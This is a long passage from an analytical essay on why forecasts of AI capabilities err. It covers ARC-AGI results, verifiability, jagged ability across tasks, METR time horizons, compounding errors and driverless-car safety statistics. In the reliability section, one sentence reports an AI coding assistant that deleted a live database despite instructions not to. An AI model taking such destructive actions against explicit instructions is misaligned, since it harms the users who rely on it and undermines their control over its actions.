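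The results within tests may conflict because questions are hard for different reasons. Adding 100-digit numbers takes many more steps than adding two-digit ones, and a day-long programming task takes many more than a ten-minute one. Extra steps give both people and models more chances to make a mistake. But exam questions often differ in the knowledge they require, and a fact that few people know may be easy for a model that has read it many times. Zhou and colleagues also used a very wide range of difficulty, from one digit to 100, which makes any correlation easier to see.

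Some common measures of human difficulty, such as disagreement between markers, don't measure effort. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) looked at AI systems that mark children's short written answers. The models were not reliably worse at marking the questions on which human markers disagreed. Human markers may disagree because a question is ambiguous, while a model may make mistakes because of a child's spelling.

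People misjudge what is hard for machines when they go by their own effort, and models are similarly poor at judging what is hard for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to predict how hard students would find exam questions. GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models generally underestimated how hard the questions were for students.

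The researchers' 2016 forecasts were more accurate than the same dates shuffled at random among the milestones, so they had some useful information about the order, though it wasn't necessarily how much effort each task takes a human.

### ARC-AGI, a test chosen to be easy for people

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks around tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Any test whose tasks are chosen this way will seem to support Moravec's paradox when it comes out, so how the scores change afterwards is more informative.

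Many people may fail a task that is described as easy for humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and that every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. Up to ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, so a task could meet that standard even if most of them failed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on one set of the original puzzles and 64% on another.

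The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a year later the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. Entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, was even faster. The best models scored below 1% when Chollet (2026) introduced it in March. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Both models could often learn what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score reached 7.78% in July.

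The July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but could not finish simple puzzle games. This looked like Moravec's paradox, but part of the explanation was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

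By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% with memory features like those OpenAI had used in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the standard set-up as the fairer comparison between companies. The set-up with memory features is arguably a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. Faisal reports that in early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with its memory features.

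Winning these games no longer requires the largest models either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public ranking using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The entry tested guesses about a game's rules and saved the confirmed ones in files.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper also underestimated AI. It predicted that people would stay more efficient, because even a program that solved a game might need many more moves to explore it. With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The paper gave no date for its prediction, which failed within six months.

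ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can invent new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, which the earlier tests depended on, may be getting harder to find, at least on a screen.

### Can a computer check the answer?

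Another way to predict which tasks AI will learn is to ask how easily someone can check the result. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that AI is easier to train on a task the easier the task is to verify. He listed five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- a computer can check many at once
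- the check closely reflects real quality
- solutions can be ranked, not just marked right or wrong

Checking an answer can take much less time than producing it, as with a Sudoku, or much more, as with a new diet, which takes moments to suggest but years to test. People can also make checking easier by preparing aids such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or test cases for a program.

Checking matters because reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he asked how far an AI can "practice" a task by starting again, making many attempts efficiently and getting a reward for success. In the rest of the post, as reproduced by MarketNews, he expected mathematics and code to advance quickly and creative work, strategy and common sense to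 lag behind. He wrote that this new kind of software automates what people can verify, whereas older software automates what they can specify.

Driving and laundry are hard to practise in this way. A car can't replay a real street scene a million times, and someone has to crumple the clothes before a robot can fold them again. Simulations help, but they can differ from real streets and real cloth. Wei thinks AI has advanced faster in software than in the physical world because software allows faster practice.

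The table compares this idea with human effort on some of the forecasts already described, plus the ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Task | Effort for most people | Quick automatic check? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | High | Yes | Too late |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | High | Yes | Too low |
| Simple Python programs | High | Yes | Too late |
| Poker | High | Yes | About right |
| Folding laundry | Low | No | Too early |
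| Driverless taxis | Low | No | Too early |
| Angry Birds | Low | Yes | Too early |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Low | Yes | Makers expected too little of AI |
| High-school history essay | High | No | About right in 2016, too late in 2022 |

The two ideas disagree only on the last three tasks, so only those can help show which is better. Angry Birds and the 2022 essay forecast fit human effort better, and ARC-AGI-3 fits checking better. Three cases are too few to choose between the ideas, particularly as all nine are examples that people found worth discussing.

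Essay writing is a problem for Wei's law. Language models learned to write passable essays mainly by imitating text, before any computer could mark essays well. Karpathy allows for this in his post, where he lists imitation as another, weaker way for models to learn. He also wrote, in a review quoted by Willison (2025), that training with automatic checks became a major stage only in 2025, so such training can't explain most of the surprises of 2021 and 2022. An early form did help in 2023, when training a model on its own correct solutions added about eight points on MATH.

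Easy checking doesn't guarantee an easy solution either. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Wei allows for this by predicting only that AI will solve the checkable problems that are "possible to solve". That makes the law hard to refute, because one can always say that an unsolved problem was impossible to solve.

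Wei's evidence also has a weakness like the one Narayanan found in Moravec's. Wei points out that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. But he adds that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore leave out many of the tasks that could show AI succeeding where answers are hard to check.

According to MarketNews, Karpathy later added a second factor, how much attention a task gets in training. This could explain why Angry Birds and ARC-AGI-3 turned out so differently, although both are scored automatically and allow unlimited attempts. The biggest laboratories largely ignored Angry Birds, while OpenAI published its own study of its ARC-AGI-3 scores within months. A forecaster who relies on how easily results can be checked must therefore also guess which tasks companies will care about, as Levy's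 failed forecast for Go shows.

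## Uneven ability: how strong peaks and weak spots produce both kinds of error

Go and Angry Birds are single tasks, but most jobs consist of many, and AI may be far better at some than at others. Forecasters may therefore expect too much or too little of AI, depending on which abilities they have in mind.

### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) gave this unevenness its usual name, the "jagged frontier", meaning the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and similar-looking tasks that it fails. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits Andrej Karpathy with the related phrase "jagged intelligence".

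The researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group in May and June 2023. Each consultant first did a task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus training in how to use it.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, from listing ideas to writing a press release. GPT-4 had done such work well in trials. The other consultants used figures and interviews to solve a business problem. The researchers meant this problem to be about as complex as the shoe project, but designed it so that GPT-4 would need human guidance to get it right.

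| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Business problem: coherence score | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

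On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about a quarter faster and wrote answers that graders scored 30% to 34% higher. On the business problem, 84% of consultants without GPT-4 answered correctly, compared with 65% of those with it, although the GPT-4 users wrote faster and more coherent answers. The GPT-4 users who had training did worst, but chance could explain the gap between them and those without training.

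Experienced professionals in the experiment could not reliably tell where the frontier was, even while they were using the system. Forecasters who have only read about a model's test scores are in a worse position. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people can't tell where it is likely to fail. The experiment can't show how much of a consultant's work lay outside the frontier, because the researchers used just one such problem and chose it to be difficult for GPT-4.

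Average gains can also hide large differences between people. The consultants who scored below average on the first task gained most from AI on the shoe project. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that AI mainly helped less skilled customer-support staff. But Otis and colleagues found that among small businesses in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones did worse.

### How uneven is AI?

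The length of task an AI model can complete, which METR calls its time horizon, varies widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons at a 50% success rate from nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance system. In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by clicking and typing, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

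A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind. Driving was falling further behind, because Tesla's system took about 20 months to double. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while something that doubles every 20 months grows by only about half, so the ratio between them increases about fivefold each year.

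These estimates are rough, since METR often had only a model's overall score and a guess at how long people would take. Inaccurate mouse clicks also caused 75% of the failures examined in the paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, so a single fault can make a model look very weak at a whole kind of work. In January, METR (2026) still described the differences between domains as "orders of magnitude".

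AI ability is also uneven within a single domain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing how long a task takes an expert was therefore not enough to predict whether GPT-5 could do it.

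The best-known recent example of uneven ability is reading clocks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top model on the ClockBench test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Yet a Google model had won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Robots were also uneven, succeeding at 89.4% of tasks in one set of simulations but only 12% of real household tasks.

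*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found much less unevenness in office work. It tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of task from a US government list of what each occupation involves. Workers with experience of the job judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. Success rates ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. The rate was less than seven percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times longer.

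Part of the reason is that the researchers tested only tasks that had written answers and for which GPT-4 had estimated that AI could save at least 10% of a worker's time. That leaves out many of AI's weak spots. Averages can also hide unevenness. A success rate of 60% could mean that models have a 60% chance of succeeding on every task, or that they always succeed on 60% of the tasks and never on the others. An employer could hand over 60% of the tasks in the second case, but could not safely hand over any in the first.

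*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It compares models with people on ten mental abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
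| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models, so newer models have no official score.

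### A job with ten tasks

A single model with one strong ability can set a benchmark record, so records show what AI does best. Different models can also hold different records. Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026) listed a different leader for each of the three ARC-AGI tests. But to replace a worker, one system has to be good enough at every essential part of the job. METR made the same point about the whole economy, where the date of automation will probably depend on the last skills that AI learns.

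Suppose an insurance claims handler has ten essential tasks, and AI becomes good enough at them in these invented years:

| Task | Year |
|---|---|
| Write routine letters | 2023 |
| Summarise repair and medical reports | 2024 |
| Check a claim against the policy | 2024 |
| Work out the payment | 2025 |
| Enter the decision in the company's software | 2027 |
| Take calls from upset customers | 2029 |
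| Notice signs of fraud | 2030 |
| Negotiate a disputed claim | 2032 |
| Follow a difficult case for a year | 2035 |
| Inspect a damaged house | 2041 |

AI masters the first task in 2023 and the last in 2041, and the median year is 2028. Three people make forecasts in 2022:

- Ann hears that AI will soon write letters as well as a claims handler, and predicts that the whole job will be gone by 2024. She is 17 years too early.
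- Ben sees a robot get stuck on the stairs of a flooded house, and decides that AI won't match claims handlers at anything before 2038. When AI sets a record on a letter-writing test in 2023, his forecast turns out to be 15 years too late.
- Carla thinks of AI as having one overall level of ability, and answers 2028 to both questions. She is five years too late about the record and 13 years too early about the job.

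Like Carla, a person can both underpredict test results and overpredict effects on jobs, without being an optimist or a sceptic, just by overlooking how far apart the dates are.

The size of both errors depends on how many tasks a job has and how uneven AI's progress is. If AI masters n tasks at random times over T years, then on average

first task: T / (n + 1) years
last task: nT / (n + 1) years

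For ten tasks spread over 22 years, the first comes after two years on average and the last after 20. For three tasks, the averages are 5.5 and 16.5 years. If the ten tasks were spread over 11 years instead, the gap between first and last would halve from 18 years to nine. Real dates are probably closer together than the formula implies, because one new model can be the first to do several of the tasks.

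Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists resembles Ann's. He judged the job by how well AI would read images, which is only part of a radiologist's work. Ben's mistake is harder to document because forecasters who expected low test scores seldom recorded which weaknesses they had in mind. The explanation fits the pattern, but the existing forecasts can't really test it. It also doesn't explain the errors about folding laundry or Angry Birds, which people forecast as single tasks.

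But uneven ability could explain why forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. Customers can pay for help with the tasks AI already does well, even if it can't yet do a whole job. In the example, an AI company could sell letter-writing to insurers 18 years before AI could replace a claims handler.

### Rearranging the job

Employers can change what a job consists of, so the last task on the list may matter less than the example suggests. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that today's jobs reflect an economy without AI. While AI still has weak spots, companies have a strong incentive to split jobs into parts and give AI only the parts it does well.

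Coey uses the O-ring model, an economic theory named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, a job succeeds only if every step does, so the chances of success for each step are multiplied together. If AI has a 99% chance of success on each of nine tasks and a 30% chance on the tenth, it completes the whole job only 27% of the time. If a person with a 95% success rate takes over the tenth task, the figure rises to 87%. A company can therefore gain a great deal by working around a single weak spot.

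Waymo has automated taxi driving while leaving people to close open doors and help stuck cars. A forecaster who expected driverless taxis only once AI could do everything a taxi driver does would have predicted them too late.

In the insurance example, AI can do seven of the ten tasks by 2030. If every task takes the same amount of time, three people could then do the work of ten, even though AI couldn't inspect a house for another 11 years. Ben's late date would be a poor guide to how many claims handlers still had jobs.

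But jobs aren't always easy to divide up. For example, someone who has never read the file may negotiate badly. METR notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and depend on knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and it found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Cheaper work can also increase demand, as may have happened in radiology. In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a professor who writes about AI expected it to change the mix of work within jobs like his before it replaced them. When jobs are rearranged, AI affects employment before it can do every task in them, but a list of tasks isn't enough to predict when.

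### Are the weak spots disappearing?

Many individual weak spots have disappeared quickly. Earlier models famously failed to count the letters in a word, but by spring 2026 this had become trivial, according to One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future*. Stanford HAI reported that in 2025 models came close to the human score on OSWorld's computer tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

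These examples don't show that AI is becoming more even overall, because its best abilities have been improving as well. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure both at once. For each task, they calculate how far a model is from the human average, in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

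Each task's z value measures how far the model is above or below people. It is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across all tasks. An index of 0 means that the model's lead over people, or its deficit, is the same size on every task.

The worked example has only two tasks, contest mathematics and the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an unevenness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index was 0.91. The newer model looks more even partly because the mathematics test has a maximum score. Perfect marks would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so the model had little room to extend its lead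 in mathematics while it improved on the puzzles.

By contrast, GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4 but slightly more uneven across the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. The average score rose from 2.7 points to 5.7, and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 3.1. GPT-5 improved greatly in mathematics and reasoning but not at all in storing long-term memories. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

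In office work, progress seems to have been fairly even. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones. They estimated that if progress continued at the same rate, the best models could do 88% to 97% of such tasks at a minimally acceptable standard by 2030. They describe this as an upper bound.

Other evidence suggests that progress has concentrated on what companies train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear speed-up after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that it might be smaller for tasks whose answers are harder to check than in mathematics and programming. A review of 2025 on the blog gleech judged that models had improved at what companies explicitly optimised, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at the rest. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes uneven ability to training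 data that record what people write and do but rarely the thinking behind it. If that is right, abilities such as lifelong learning may stay weak until someone finds another way to teach them.

Adam Khoja, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, is more optimistic. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that most of the remaining gaps need only ordinary research and engineering. In a later note on the essay, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with 95 points must have at least five out of ten in every ability, so Khoja is in effect predicting that the deepest weak spots on this list will soon be gone. But the list leaves out physical skills, so a model could score 100 and still be unable to inspect a damaged house.

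## Reliability thresholds and rare cases

An AI system may be able to do every part of a job and still fail too often to be trusted with it. Reliability is how often a system succeeds on repeated attempts at the same kind of task. Benchmark scores rise whenever the average success rate rises, but customers and regulators may not accept a system until its failures are very rare. A forecaster who watches only the average can therefore predict deployment years too early.

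### How errors compound

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the task's success rate is p^n, as in the O-ring model.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Compounding errors can lead forecasters to expect a capability too early or too late. A system that gets 99% of its steps right fails at nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks, so forecasters who look only at accuracy per step may expect dependable agents too early. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on those tasks from 37% to 90%. Forecasters who see agents fail at most long tasks may therefore expect the failures to continue for years, when one more improvement of that size would eliminate most of them.

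Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose a system succeeds on 99.9% of steps in half of its tasks and 98.1% in the other half, for an average of 99%. It then completes 53% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% chance of success, because more of its errors fall in tasks that would have failed anyway.

A system is less able to catch another's mistakes if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that used the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of a model may add little protection.

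Error correction can make up for a lot of unreliability. If a check after each step finds nine out of ten errors and the system redoes those steps, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.1%, and the success rate on 100 steps rises to about 90%. But the mistakes have to be reversible. A coding agent can rewrite a program that fails a test, but it may be unable to restore deleted data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

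### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizons measure a similar decline in success, using the length of a task instead of the number of steps. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For the other tasks, it mostly relies on experts' estimates. The professionals are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

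An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives is equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, while h and s are the numbers that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the length of task at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

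t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/s)

For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in spring 2026, the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50% horizon was about 17.4 hours, although METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 equals 1/4, so the two readings give the slope:

3.1 = 17.4 × (1/4)^(1/s)
1/s = ln(17.4 / 3.1) / ln 4 ≈ 1.244, so s ≈ 0.80

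At a 99% success rate, 1/p − 1 equals 1/99, so the horizon is 17.4 × (1/99)^1.244 = 0.057 hours, or about three and a half minutes. The same formula gives the other extrapolated rows in this table.

| Success rate | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | METR's reading |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | METR's reading |
| 90% | 68 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | 27 minutes | Extrapolation |
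| 99% | 3.4 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | Extrapolation |

The extrapolated figures are only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. A broken task or a change of method would also affect a 99% horizon much more than the horizons METR does publish.

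Even small changes in the assumptions shift the 99% horizon. If the true 50% horizon were 16 hours, the 99% horizon would rise to 4.2 minutes, because the curve through the two readings would be steeper. If instead every minute of work carried the same small risk of failure, a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes. It would also imply an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours, well above METR's reading, so the constant-risk assumption does not fit Mythos Preview.

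The 99% figure also falls on a problematic part of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. An agent might therefore succeed nearly as often on half-hour tasks as on three-minute ones, whether or not it reaches 99%.

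Models also sometimes fail at tasks that should be very easy for them, which distorts the whole curve. METR recalculated the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical record was better than the real one. The same note cites research suggesting that people fail at about one trivial task in every 100 to 200, so an employer who insists on 99.9% reliability from AI may be asking for more than the staff achieve.

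The 50% readings are also uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long they take people.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

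In the table, the 50% horizon is about 300 times the 99% horizon, or a little over eight doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would need nearly three years to go from completing half of 17-hour tasks to completing 99% of them. A forecaster who treated a 50% success rate as good enough could therefore predict a capability that much too early. This estimate assumes the 99% horizon grows as fast as the others, which METR expects.

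### Newer measurements

METR updated its tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed tests useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar".

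Two companies have also measured how well their agents do employees' own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

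The companies' internal figures differ from METR's tests much more at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used other benchmark scores to estimate what METR's tests would show for the companies' models. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

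The internal figures may understate what the agents can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while an employee may ask for something vague or impossible. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent can reach an 80% success rate. But a company that hands real work to agents also has to deal with vague requests, so the internal figures are probably a better guide than METR's to how much supervision such work needs.

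### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Driving requires much higher reliability than most office work because a single failure can kill someone. Human drivers have few fatal crashes for the distance they cover, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

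The calculation treats each mile as a step. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver, so that F is 1.09 in 100 million. If that car had only a 5% chance of covering n miles without a death, then a real car that managed it would probably be safer. The required distance is therefore

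(1 − F)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than half of one percent of the distance. That was too little to show that they were as safe as human drivers, even if they were.

The figure is also a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. Under the report's formula for imperfect cars, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

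Driverless Future objects that the report counts deaths instead of fatal crashes, even though one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes makes human drivers look slightly safer and raises the required distance to about 290 million miles. Accepting 50% confidence lowers that distance to 67 million miles.

Another objection is that engineers know more about a car than how far it has driven. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues argued that confidence in a car after safe driving depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand. Suppose a new car is either ten times safer than a human driver or three times more dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who initially gave the dangerous version a 50% chance should lower that to 4%, while someone who initially gave it a 10% chance should lower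 that to about 0.5%.

Companies did not wait for this kind of proof. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, long before its cars had driven 275 million miles without a driver. The calculation shows why nobody could be sure in advance that such a service was safe, but it does not by itself explain why the forecasts of the 2010s were too early.

### The long tail

Another part of the explanation is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A driverless car may meet a police officer directing traffic, a mattress in the road or a flooded underpass. The following made-up numbers show why such situations are hard to eliminate.

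| Kinds of situation | Each kind occurs once every | Any of them occurs once every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| 100 | 100,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| 1,000 | 1 million miles | 1,000 miles |
| 10,000 | 10 million miles | 1,000 miles |

Altogether, the car meets an unusual situation about every 250 miles. A 20-mile demonstration would include no unusual situations about 92% of the time, so a car that could not handle any of them would usually look finished. Demonstrations are therefore a poor basis for a forecast.

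Now suppose the company teaches the car to handle each kind of situation the first time it comes up. After 10,000 miles of testing, the car would still meet a new kind about every 310 miles, and after 10 million miles, about every 2,700 miles. A thousand times as much testing would make new kinds of situation only about nine times rarer.

Real cars should do better than this. They can handle many new situations using what they learned from similar ones, companies can test them in simulations, and a car can often stop when its software can't determine what to do. But a large service encounters rare situations more often. At half a million rides a week, something that happens once in a million rides comes up about every two weeks.

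### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Sataua reported in Fortune.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. At the human rate in the RAND report, 270 million miles of driving would result in about 208 reported injuries, and 82% fewer would be about 37. But the result depends on how Waymo chose the comparable drivers, since crash rates vary between cities and kinds of road.

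The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in that distance, so even a record with none would fall just short of the 95% standard that Kalra and Paddock used.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

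The freeway ban is consistent with the injury figures, because a car can be safer than a human driver over millions of miles and still do something in a rare situation that almost no human driver would do. Regulators may react more strongly to a strange mistake than to an ordinary one, partly because it is hard to know what else the car might get wrong.

Driverless cars also share software, so they can make the same mistake together. Several cars entered the closure, and during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 many sent requests for help at once. If one driverless car ignores a closure, the rest of the fleet may be about to do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers. A regulator therefore has good reason to stop the whole fleet.

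Waymo has nevertheless built a large service with cars that can't handle every rare situation, because they can stop and ask for help. This works as long as the cars recognise the situations they can't handle. The freeway closure was a worse kind of failure because cars drove in instead of stopping outside.

### Are AI agents becoming more consistent?

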